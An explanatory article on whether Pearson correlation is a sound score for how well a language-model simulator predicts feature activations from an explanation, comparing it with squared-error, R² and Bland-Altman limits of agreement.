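# Whether correlation is the right measure of how faithfully a feature explanation predicts activations

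## How an explanation is scored by predicting activations

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another model respond to. Researchers automate this work because models have too many neurons to study by hand. Even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200. To test an explanation, researchers usually give it to a language model and have that model predict where in a new text the neuron will be active and where it will be quiet. They score the explanation by the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations.

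Correlation is high when the predicted activations rise and fall with the true ones, even if the predictions are all too high or span too narrow a range. Researchers in medicine and psychology have argued for decades about whether correlation is good enough when two sets of numbers are supposed to match. Whether it is good enough for scoring explanations depends on what people want the explanations for and on exactly how the scoring procedure works.

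### Neurons, features and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that produces one number, its activation, for each token. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., Transluce, 2024) uses "feature" for any function that takes the model's internal state and returns a single real number. This includes neurons and also directions in the model's internal space. A direction's activation is how far the state lies along it.

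Neurons make awkward subjects for a one-line explanation, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write the value of its feature number $i$ on a token $x$ as

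$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations at some layer of the language model, training sets the values of $W$, $b_d$ and $b_e$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The autoencoder rebuilds $\phi(x)$ by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to keep both the error in the rebuilt list and the sum of the feature values small. Penalizing that sum pushes most values to exactly zero, so only a few features are active on any token.

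An SAE feature of this kind therefore never has a negative activation, and its activation is usually zero. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B can have positive or negative activations, and Choi and colleagues write a separate description for each sign. Neither kind of activation has natural units, so an activation of 3 could be weak for one feature and the maximum for another.

### One feature through the pipeline

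The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. The procedure involves three models. An explainer writes an explanation of a neuron in the subject model, and a simulator predicts the neuron's activations from that explanation. Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features later that year. GPT-4 described one of these features as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the description scored 0.55.

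To get such a description, the researcher runs the subject model over a large collection of texts and keeps those on which the feature is most active. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts and kept the top 20, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). The explainer receives each text as a list of tokens, each with its activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and describes the pattern in a phrase. For the W feature, the high numbers would sit beside words like "was" and "Western", and zeros beside nearly everything else.

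The simulator then gets the phrase and a text without its activations. In OpenAI's released code, the prompt begins with worked examples from other neurons and a reminder that most activations will be 0. The text follows, one token per line, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. GPT-4 assigns probabilities to possible next tokens at every position in its input, so the code can calculate the activations from those probabilities without having GPT-4 write an answer. For each "unknown", the code takes the fifteen most likely tokens at that position, keeps those that are numbers from 0 to 10, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and calculates the weighted average. For example, if the simulator puts 20% on 4, 60% on 6 and 20% on 8, the simulated activation is 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.

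The placeholders save money by letting the simulator handle a whole text in one pass. A slower version in the same code sends a separate prompt for every token. Because the prediction is an average, it can be a level to which the simulator gave no probability. For example, if the simulator puts 90% on 0 and 10% on 10, the prediction is 1. A low simulated value can therefore mean "weakly active" or "probably silent, but possibly at full strength", and the number alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

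The next step is to compare the predictions with the actual activations. The figures below are made up, but they have the right form for the W feature on a short sentence.

| Token | True activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 2.0 | 6 |
| the | 0 | 1 |
| wolf | 1.5 | 7 |
| wait | 1.5 | 5 |
| here | 0 | 1 |

The score is Pearson's correlation coefficient. Write $s_t$ for the simulated activation of token $t$, $a_t$ for the true one, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ for the two means. Then

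$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \; \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

For each token, the formula multiplies how far the prediction lies above or below the average prediction by how far the true value lies above or below the average true value. It adds up these products and divides the sum by a quantity that depends only on how spread out each list is, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the example, the means are 4 and 1, the products add up to 10, and the two sums of squares are 32 and 3.5, so r is 10 divided by the square root of 112, or about 0.94. A score of 0 means the predictions have no linear relation to the true values. If either list is constant, for example because the simulator predicted 0 for every token, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

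A real test covers many more tokens, on texts that the explainer did not receive, and usually mixes the feature's most activating texts with some random ones. Choi and colleagues use 20 top-activating texts and 5 random ones, pool the tokens from all 25, and compute a single correlation. The OpenAI code also pools tokens when it scores several texts. According to a comment in the code, averaging a separate correlation for each text would give a different number. Later papers use both methods and call both results a simulation score.

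The scores separate good explanations from bad ones. Choi and colleagues list five candidate descriptions for one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. The one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while one about capital letters scored 0.28, one about stability and reliability 0.08, and a vague one about technical information 0.01. High scores were rare at first. OpenAI reported in its 2023 announcement that a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The first five features in Cunningham and colleagues' arbitrarily ordered list scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

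### Why correlation, when the code had other scores

In the first row of the table, the simulator predicted 6 and the true activation was 2.0. These numbers are on different scales, so the difference between them shouldn't be read as an error of 4. The prompt uses a range from 0 to 10 because those numbers are convenient tokens for a language model to put probabilities on, and OpenAI's programmers labelled the range as arbitrary in the code. Correlation avoids the problem because it compares each value only with the mean and spread of its own list.

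There was another way around it, and the same code makes room for it. Beside the correlation, the record for each scored simulation has a field for R², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true activations. It has a third field for a score based on absolute deviations:

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } |a_t - s_t|}{\text{mean of } |a_t|}$$

Both of these scores drop when a prediction is at the wrong level, so they make sense only after someone has mapped the simulated values onto the feature's units. The record can hold a simulation from before and after that step. But the two extra fields are optional, and the program returns the correlation as the "preferred" score. So OpenAI's team had measures of agreement available from the start but chose a measure of association as the default. Atkinson and Feucht describe a stricter test, which puts the predicted activations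 back into the subject model, as the gold standard, and explain that Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because the stricter test was expensive.

People often describe the score as showing more than it does. OpenAI's announcement took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, in GPT-4's judgment, the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when it is strongly active. This is a claim about how much of the behavior the explanation gets right, and a correlation supports it only if we first allow the predictions to be shifted and rescaled to fit the activations.

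### The score in current use

Researchers still use simulation to score explanations, though they have added other scores. Zhang and Wang (October 2026) call the approach of Bills and colleagues the standard pipeline for judging whether a feature has a single coherent meaning, although they propose a different way of testing the explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines four metrics for SAE features. One is simulation, scored with Pearson's r. In the other three, a language model sorts examples into a few classes instead of predicting an activation level for each token.

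Researchers have also used the score to compare kinds of SAE. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a Google DeepMind team had Gemini Flash explain 1,000 features from each SAE and simulate their activations, again on a scale of 0 to 10. The team reported a small but notable gain in mean correlation for its new design, JumpReLU, over an earlier one. The simulator was tested on the same texts that the explainer had used, which makes the test easier. The method is also used for image models. *LINE* (2026) evaluates explanations of vision neurons by having SigLIP, an image-and-text model, predict the neuron's activation on each picture, and again computing a Pearson correlation.

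*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses correlation both to define the right explanation of a feature and to test the explanations a model produces. The paper fine-tunes language models to take in a feature directly and describe it in words. It defines the right explanation as the one that maximizes the correlation between simulated and true activations, averaged over texts. On SAE features held out from training, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached an average correlation of 0.451, slightly above the 0.433 of the reference labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions that also supplied the training labels. For these features, the researchers could also ask a language model how closely the new descriptions resembled the reference ones. Raw activation vectors have no reference descriptions, so the researchers had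 only the simulation score. That score provides much of the evidence for the paper's main finding, that a model explains its own internals better than another model does. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.497 on its own activation vectors, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.211 after training on the same task.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Pearson correlation both to select explanations and to report results. The system splits a neuron's behavior into several meanings and refines the explanation of each one by trial and error. In each of up to five rounds, a language model receives the earlier explanations with their scores and proposes eight new candidates, and the system selects the one with the highest score. Refinement raised the correlation from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.539 to 0.620 in layer 9 of Gemma-2-2B. Liu and colleagues describe this correlation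 as a measure of the explanation's faithfulness.

Researchers have optimized for the correlation score since it was introduced. Bills and colleagues held the simulator's predictions fixed and adjusted the feature, searching for directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL that fit their explanations better. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Optimization makes the choice of metric more important. Faults that correlation cannot detect already lead to some wrong grades, and when correlation also selects the explanations, nothing in the process corrects those faults.

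### Ranking, firing and value

People can want different things from an explanation such as "words beginning with w". To find the texts that activate the feature most strongly, they need it to rank texts correctly. To know whether the feature was involved in a particular answer, they need it to predict when the feature fires, meaning when its activation is above zero or above some threshold. To replace the feature's activation with a predicted one, they need it to predict the value itself, in the right units.

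The simulation of the wolf sentence, with its r of 0.94, does differently on order, firing and values. The order is slightly wrong because the simulator put "wolf" above "Will", though "Will" had the higher real activation. Firing is perfect if the cut-off is anywhere between 1 and 5 on the simulated scale, but poor if it is zero, because then all five tokens count as active. Nobody can judge the values until someone decides how much real activation one simulated point represents.

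The three uses of the pipeline need not share one metric. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes many evaluation methods in a common form, with the metric as a separate part. Earlier work on vision neurons used a measure of overlap, the number of cases where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of those holds. Bills and colleagues used Pearson's r. A test can also be designed to ignore how strongly the feature activates. In one test described by the research group EleutherAI, a language model writes new texts to match the explanation, and the score is the number of texts that activate the feature.

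There is a decent argument for ignoring activation levels in the score, because most explanations do not mention them. Of Cunningham and colleagues' five explanations, one notes "moderate to low activation" for personal names beside its main trigger, the number 5, but the other four only name a topic or a pattern. Choi and colleagues found that the explainer handled lists of tokens and numbers badly, so they only highlight the tokens whose activation passes a threshold, which gives the explainer little basis for describing levels. If an explanation omits levels, the simulator has to guess them, and a metric that penalizes wrong levels then partly measures the simulator. But a high correlation does not reveal whether the levels were right, wrong or never part of the explanation, and someone who needs the activation value has to know which.

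## What Pearson correlation counts and what it ignores

A simulator can predict too high by the same amount on every token, or triple every difference in activation between tokens, and still get a correlation of 1. This follows from the formula for r, and a little more algebra shows how large the errors can be when the correlation is high.

### Why shifting and stretching the predictions leaves r unchanged

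From here on, the letter s stands for a standard deviation. The simulated activation of token t is therefore now $p_t$, for "prediction", while the true activation is still $a_t$. Suppose someone replaces every $p_t$ with $\alpha p_t + \beta$, where α is a positive number and β is any number. The mean prediction changes from $\bar{p}$ to $\alpha\bar{p} + \beta$, so each prediction's distance from the mean becomes

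$$(\alpha p_t + \beta) - (\alpha \bar{p} + \beta) = \alpha (p_t - \bar{p})$$

The shift β has dropped out. The numerator of r is a sum of products that each contain one of these distances, so it scales by α. The denominator contains the square root of the sum of their squares, so it scales by |α|. r therefore stays the same if α is positive and only changes sign if α is negative.

This is why computing the correlation of 0.94 for the wolf sentence didn't require deciding how much activation one simulated point represents. OpenAI's procedure includes a calibration step that fits a straight line from the simulated values to the neuron's own units. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that, for the same reason, this step cannot change the correlation as long as the line slopes upwards.

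The proof covers only straight lines. In Chen's counterexample, the true values are 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1 and 4. The predictions are in the right order, but r is about 0.96. So r is stricter than a test of ranking, because it also drops when equal steps in the true values correspond to unequal steps in the predictions.

The factor α can also be tiny. Suppose the true activations range from 0 to 6, and the predictions increase linearly with them from 1.00 to 1.03. Then r is 1, although anyone reading the predictions would conclude that the feature activates about equally on every token. A simulator can easily produce such predictions if its output is a probability-weighted average. It may put nearly all its probability on the same answer for every token, with slight shifts between tokens, and r is the same as if those shifts covered the feature's whole range.

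### Splitting the squared error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $(p_t - a_t)^2$, and it does react to shifts and stretches. To see how it relates to r, start from a fact about any list of numbers: the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Applied to the list of errors, this gives

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p - a)$$

Let $s_p$ and $s_a$ be the standard deviations of the predictions and the true activations, computed by dividing by the number of tokens. The variance of a difference is $s_p^2 + s_a^2 - 2 r s_a s_p$. Subtracting $2 s_a s_p$ and adding it back turns this into a square plus a remainder:

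$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2 + (s_p - s_a)^2 + 2 s_a s_p (1 - r)$$

The difference of means is the bias, and its square holds the error in overall level. The difference of standard deviations holds the error in range, from predictions that swing too widely or too narrowly around their own mean. Everything that no shift or stretch can repair is in the last term: missed activations, false alarms, tokens in the wrong order, and bends like the 0, 1, 4 above. Correlation appears only there. (Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, a stricter relative of r, also falls when the means or the spreads differ.)

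A simulation score measures what weather forecasters call "association", the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations. They distinguish this from "bias", which compares the mean forecast with the mean observation, and "accuracy", the level of agreement between forecast and truth. These terms come from a list drawn up by the meteorologist Allan Murphy and used by the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research.

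Murphy also worked out how a score based on squared error depends on r, in a 1988 paper on skill scores. A skill score says how much better a forecast does than some simple reference. If the reference is the mean of the true values, the skill score is R². Dividing the MSE by $s_a^2$, subtracting the result from one and collecting the terms gives

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_p}{s_a}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{p} - \bar{a}}{s_a}\right)^2$$

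climpred, a software package for checking climate forecasts, implements Murphy's score in this way, from the correlation, a "conditional bias" and an "unconditional bias". The unconditional bias is the error in level again. The conditional bias is an error that depends on how high the prediction is. When a simulator exaggerates, for instance, its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

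*How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023), which rewrites another forecasting score in terms of means, standard deviations and r, describes such decompositions as common. Economists had a version before Murphy. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) cites Mincer and Zarnowitz, who split squared error into mean, slope and residual components in 1969.

The spread term in the MSE formula is zero when the predictions vary as much as the truth, while the spread penalty in Murphy's formula is zero when they vary only r times as much. They differ because the last term of the MSE formula also contains $s_p$, so a simulator that is often wrong can reduce its squared error by making its predictions less extreme. For example, a simulator with the right mean, the right spread and an r of 0.5 has an R² of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, no better than predicting the mean for every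 token. Halving its spread raises R² to 0.25. Correlation is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't reward a simulator for making less extreme predictions when it is unsure.

Since both penalties are squares, R² can't exceed r². This makes low correlations more informative than high ones. The description of the W feature scored 0.55, so no shift or rescaling of its predictions can account for more than about 30% of the variance. At OpenAI's threshold of 0.8, the limit is 64%. The correlation doesn't measure how far below that limit the actual predictions fall. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) makes this point about the anomaly correlation, which forecasters compute on departures from the usual climate. The paper calls the square of that correlation a measure of potential skill rather than actual skill.

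### Two predictors that the measures rank differently

In a hypothetical sample of ten tokens, a feature has an activation of 0 on seven tokens and activations of 2, 4 and 6 on the other three. Predictor A predicts 1.5 times the true activation, plus 1. Predictor B predicts 0 when the feature is off and 4 whenever it is on.

| Token | True activation | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
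| Each of the first seven | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eighth | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ninth | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Tenth | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The true activations have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 4.16, so their standard deviation $s_a$ is about 2.04. Predictor A has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 3.06. Predictor B has the correct mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.83.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
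| Error in level, $(\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2$ | 2.56 | 0 |
| Error in spread, $(s_p - s_a)^2$ | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Remaining error, $2 s_a s_p (1 - r)$ | 0 | 0.76 |
| MSE | 3.60 | 0.80 |
| r | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| R² | 0.13 | 0.81 |

A does better on correlation, but B does much better on squared error. In Murphy's form, A starts from an r² of 1, then loses 0.25 for exaggerating the variation in activations and 0.62 for getting their average wrong, which leaves 0.13. B starts from 0.81 and loses nothing. Its "on" value of 4 is the average of 2, 4 and 6, and when an on/off predictor uses the group averages, the ratio of its spread to that of the activations always equals its correlation.

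Each measure suits a different use of the predictions. Subtracting 1 from A and dividing by 1.5 gives the true activations exactly, but no adjustment of B can recover the difference between the 2 and the 6. A therefore deserves the higher score for what the explanation conveyed to the simulator, provided that somebody will fit the scale afterwards. If somebody uses the numbers as they stand, A is much worse, because it predicts activity on seven tokens where the feature was inactive and overshoots the strongest activation by 4.

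### What "variance explained" can mean

R² is often called "variance explained", but interpretability papers use that phrase for several quantities, so replacing r with "variance explained" would not fully specify the measure. Most of these quantities measure how well an SAE reconstructs all the activations at a layer, so their errors and variances are sums over many dimensions. The same choices of definition arise when predicting a single feature.

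*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the fraction of variance unexplained, which it defines as the mean squared error divided by the total variance of the data. One minus this fraction is R² as defined above. The fraction is greater than 1 when the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the variance of the errors instead of the mean squared error. Adding a constant to every error doesn't change the variance, so this definition doesn't penalize a reconstruction for being off by the same amount everywhere.

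Neuroscientists also use "variance explained" to mean the squared correlation. Pospisil and Bair (2021) say in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* that researchers commonly use this measure to validate models of neural data. It ignores errors in level and scale, and squaring also removes the sign of r.

For predictor B, variance explained is 0.81 under all three definitions. For predictor A, it is 0.13 when computed from the mean squared error, 0.75 from the variance of the errors, and 1.00 as the squared correlation. A reader who sees only "variance explained: 75%" cannot tell that the predictions are also too high on every token.

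Papers also differ in whether they average before or after dividing. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, described the problem in a forum note after running into it himself. The definition he considers sensible divides the total squared error over all samples by the total squared distance from the mean. SAELens and SAEBench, two widely used SAE toolkits, computed a ratio for each sample and then averaged the ratios. A third version computes a ratio for each dimension and averages those.

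The order of summing and dividing can matter a lot. Suppose one token's activations lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and the SAE rebuilds them with a squared error of 4, while another token's lie at a squared distance of 4 and the squared error is 2. Dividing the total error by the total squared distance gives 6/104, so the SAE explains 94% of the variance. Averaging the two tokens' separate ratios, 0.04 and 0.5, gives 0.27, so the SAE explains only 73%. The second calculation gives much more weight to tokens near the mean.

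Heimersheim had compared his own figures, computed from totals, with SAEBench figures computed from averaged ratios, and got what he called nonsense results. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean when calculating the variance. He considered this the smaller error, but correcting it lowered the figures for simple clustering in his logs by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, in one case from 80.4% to 72.0%. The two definitions gave roughly proportional results across the SAEs he plotted, though the ratio differed between layers. Comparisons within one paper may therefore still be valid under a questionable definition, as long as the paper uses it consistently.

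Papers from 2026 still compute the quantity in different ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) computes a ratio for each datapoint and then averages the ratios. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) follows SAEBench and computes the quantity "per token and aggregated", although its printed formula, an expected squared error over a variance, is easy to misread as a ratio of totals.

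Even with an agreed formula for R², a large variance in the denominator can make a result look better than it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. They found that an SAE could explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, because the variance outside it is a small share of the total. A single feature has only one direction, but a few very large activations can still supply most of the variance in the denominator of its R².

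### When the simulator predicts a constant

An explanation may be so vague, or so far from anything in the test texts, that the simulator predicts 0 for every token. The correlation is then undefined because $s_p = 0$, but the MSE is still defined and equals the squared bias plus the variance of the true activations. Predicting 0 for all ten tokens in the example above gives an MSE of 5.6 and an R² of −0.35, while predicting their mean activation, 1.2, every time gives an R² of 0.

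Anyone who averages correlations over many features must decide how to handle the undefined ones. Suppose 80 of 100 features score 0.5 and the other 20 have undefined correlations. The average is 0.5 if those 20 are left out and 0.4 if they count as zeros. Leaving them out favors an explainer that fails completely on a feature over one that does slightly better, because the undefined score is excluded from the average while a correlation of 0.05 lowers it.

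### Pooling tokens or averaging over texts

Correlation is also undefined when the true activations are constant, which is common with SAE features because a randomly chosen text often contains no token on which the feature fires. If a researcher computes r separately for each text and averages the results, such a text has no score, no matter how many activations the simulator wrongly predicted on it. Choi and colleagues include random texts to penalize descriptions that are too broad, and the penalty works because they pool the tokens from all texts before computing r.

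Pooling tokens across texts can give a positive correlation even when the correlation within every text is negative. Suppose a feature's true activations are 4 and 6 in one text and 0 and 2 in another, and the simulator predicts 6 and 4 for the first text and 2 and 0 for the second. The simulator reverses the order within each text, so r is −1 for both texts and the average is −1. Pooled over all four tokens, r is 0.6, because the simulator correctly predicted higher activations for the first text than for the second.

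Chen gives an exact formula for the two contributions:

$$r = r_b \sqrt{B_a B_p} + r_w \sqrt{(1 - B_a)(1 - B_p)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each text's mean from its tokens, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' mean predictions and their mean true activations, with longer texts counting for more. The number $B_a$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between texts, and $B_p$ is the same share for the predictions. In the small example both shares are 0.8, so the within-text part contributes −0.2 and the between-text part 0.8.

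The between-text part can be large in real tests. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release and tested a predictor that gives every token in a text that text's true mean activation. It cannot distinguish tokens within a text, yet it scored 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4 had no access to the true means, but it shows that on these texts a simulator could get a higher pooled score than GPT-4 without predicting which words activate the neuron.

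Splitting the score also changes how to read a comparison between simulators. On the same neurons, the commercial model Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of the difference came from telling texts apart and only 0.010 from telling tokens apart within a text. When Chen compared the two simulators by rank correlation, Jev had no detectable lead. On a different set of passages, cut at random positions around the activations of 49 SAE features, Jev scored 0.331, and 0.285 of that came from within the passages. So a high pooled score can reflect skill at telling tokens apart within a text, but checking this requires splitting the score.

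Published descriptions do not always make clear which correlation the researchers computed. Choi and colleagues' overview describes an average correlation across the held-out texts, although they pool the tokens. Li and colleagues average over texts, so their 0.451 would not be directly comparable with the scores in Choi and colleagues' database even if the models and features were the same. Van der Ben and colleagues define their simulation score as a correlation over tokens, but their published prompt asks the simulator for one number per text. If the scoring followed that prompt, the score could not reflect whether the simulator knew which token in a text activated the feature.

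## The clinical argument against using correlation for agreement

Before a hospital replaces a large lung-function meter with a pocket-sized one, someone has to check that the two give similar readings. In the 1970s, medical researchers usually did this by measuring a group of people with both instruments and reporting the correlation. The British medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland criticized this practice in *Measurement in Medicine* (1983), a paper for other statisticians. They then made the case to doctors, with a worked example, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), which became the most cited paper in the history of *The Lancet*.

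Their objections apply only partly to simulation scores. A researcher scoring an explanation knows the true activation exactly, whereas a doctor rarely knows a patient's true value. A simulator's ratings and a feature's activations also have no common unit, unlike the readings from two lung-function meters, which are both in liters per minute.

### The practice they attacked

Bland (2005), in *Measuring agreement between measurements*, traces the argument to a paper that a colleague brought him, saying something was wrong with it. The paper compared two ways of measuring stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat. The researchers measured each of 20 patients several times by both methods and computed a separate correlation for each patient. The correlations ranged from −0.77 to 0.80 and only one was statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the methods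 did not agree. But if a patient's stroke volume stays constant, the readings vary only because of measurement error, and the two methods' errors have no reason to rise and fall together. The correlations would then be near zero however small the errors were.

Altman had met the same problem in studies of blood pressure. He also found other researchers using tests of agreement that were no better. One group said two methods agreed if their means did not differ significantly. Another fitted a regression line and said the methods disagreed because the slope was not 1. Random error in the readings on the horizontal axis flattens the line, so the slope falls below 1 even when neither method is biased.

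Two of Bland and Altman's five reasons against r follow from the algebra of the previous section: r measures association rather than agreement, and a change of scale doesn't affect it. Skinfold calipers, for example, measure a double layer of fat. Their readings correlate perfectly with the same readings halved, but a clinic could not mix the two in its records. Correlation also increases with the range of the measured quantity in the sample. A significance test of r is irrelevant, because two instruments built to measure the same thing are almost certainly related.

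Lastly, data that agree poorly can still correlate highly. In one study of newborns, babies with a gestational age of 35 weeks by one method were between 34 and 39.5 weeks by another, yet the correlation between the two methods was 0.85. That is above 0.8, OpenAI's threshold for a good neuron explanation.

### The peak flow meters

For the worked example, Bland measured 17 colleagues and relatives with a large Wright peak flow meter and a mini version of it. Peak flow is the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out. These five people show how the readings compare, in liters per minute:

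| Subject | Large meter | Mini meter | Large minus mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 478 | 477 | 1 |
| 1 | 494 | 512 | −18 |
| 8 | 442 | 380 | 62 |
| 16 | 423 | 350 | 73 |
| 15 | 178 | 259 | −81 |

Over all 17 people, r is 0.94. Bland and Altman's alternative starts from the last column. The mean of the 17 differences, $\bar{d}$, estimates the bias and comes to −2.1. Their standard deviation, $s$, is 38.8. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and the two ends of that range are the "limits of agreement":

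$$\bar{d} - 2s = -2.1 - 2 \times 38.8 = -79.7 \qquad \bar{d} + 2s = -2.1 + 2 \times 38.8 = 75.5$$

So the mini meter may read about 80 liters per minute higher than the large one, or 76 lower. (The paper reverses these two directions.) Bland and Altman call this unacceptable for clinical purposes. The limits are uncertain because the study had only 17 people. The 95% confidence interval for the lower limit runs from −114 to −45, but even the more favorable ends of the intervals for both limits leave large discrepancies.

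These meters have almost no bias, although the example is often used to show that correlation overlooks bias. Their readings also have nearly the same spread, with standard deviations of 116 and 113. If we split the mean squared difference into the three terms from the previous section, errors of level and spread together make up about 1% of it. The rest is scatter, which does affect r. Using R² would not have revealed the problem either, since it is 0.89, the same as r², with the large meter as the truth. Both are high because they measure scatter relative to the differences between people, and Bland had picked people with very different lungs. But a doctor treating one patient needs to know the size of the error in liters per minute.

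### Why r depends on who is in the sample

Bland explains the effect of range with a simple model. Suppose each reading is the true value plus an error that is independent of everything else. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the true values in the sample, and let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be those of the two methods' errors. The expected correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2)(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2)}}$$

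If both instruments have an error standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.9 in a sample whose true values have a standard deviation $\sigma_T$ of 3, and 0.5 in a sample where $\sigma_T$ is 1. The instruments are equally good in both samples and have the same limits of agreement. For the stroke-volume patients, measured one at a time, $\sigma_T$ was close to zero, so the expected correlation was also close to zero.

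In real data, correlation tends to be lower when the measured quantity varies less. Diastolic blood pressure varies less from person to person than systolic pressure, and the correlation between methods was lower for diastolic pressure in all 11 comparisons that Altman collected. In the peak flow data, r is 0.88 for people who blow less than 500 liters per minute and 0.90 for those who blow more, both lower than for the whole sample. Bland and Altman remark that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree worse in each half of the sample than in the whole.

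The formula changes for explanations because a true activation has no measurement error. If the predictions are in the feature's units and equal the truth plus independent error, the expected correlation is $\sigma_T / \sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_B^2}$, where $\sigma_B$ is now the standard deviation of the simulator's error. A simulator with $\sigma_B = 1$ would score 0.89 on texts where the activations have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.45 on texts where it is 0.5. The objection therefore still applies to any comparison between scores from different collections of text.

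But this is not a reason to switch to R². For the same simulator, R² falls from 0.75 on the first texts to −3 on the second, a much bigger drop than correlation's. The concordance coefficient and the intraclass correlation also measure error relative to spread. A measure that avoids this has to be in the feature's own units, like the limits of agreement, but then features can't be compared with each other, because an error of 1 may be trivial for one and enormous for another.

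There is also a case for using a measure that depends on the range of activations. A clinician wants to know how wrong the next reading may be, but an explanation is supposed to account for the variation in a feature's activations. It is reasonable to ask how much of that variation it captures, provided the texts are the ones that matter. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, themselves allow r only when the sample represents the population of interest. Tests that deliberately include a feature's strongest activations don't meet that condition.

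### How much error is too much

In Bland and Altman's view, how narrow the limits of agreement must be is a clinical decision, which researchers should make before they see the data. They suggest that two peak flow meters could replace each other if they rarely differed by more than 10 liters per minute, and probably could not if they differed by 100. They accepted a new oxygen monitor, for instance, with limits of −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, although it had a small but consistent bias.

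One could object that someone who reports an error in liters per minute still has to decide whether it is small enough, just as someone who reports an r of 0.94 has to decide whether that is high enough, and r at least has a fixed maximum. The clinical reply is that a doctor can judge an error of 80 liters per minute by asking whether it would change a patient's treatment, and there is no comparable question for a correlation.

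This reply is weaker for a feature, because few people know what an error of 0.7 in an activation would change. How much error is tolerable depends on the intended use. If a monitoring system raises an alarm when the feature exceeds 3, only errors that move a prediction across 3 matter. Someone who only wants to know what the feature responds to has no tolerance to state, so limits of agreement would be of little help.

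### When the spread grows with the level

The limits also assume that the differences have the same mean and standard deviation at every level, which is often untrue. In one of Bland and Altman's examples, which compares two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens, the scatter grew steeply as the values rose. Their usual remedy is to take logarithms first. The limits are then ratios, in this case 0.80 and 1.27, so one measurement may be from 20% below the other to 27% above it.

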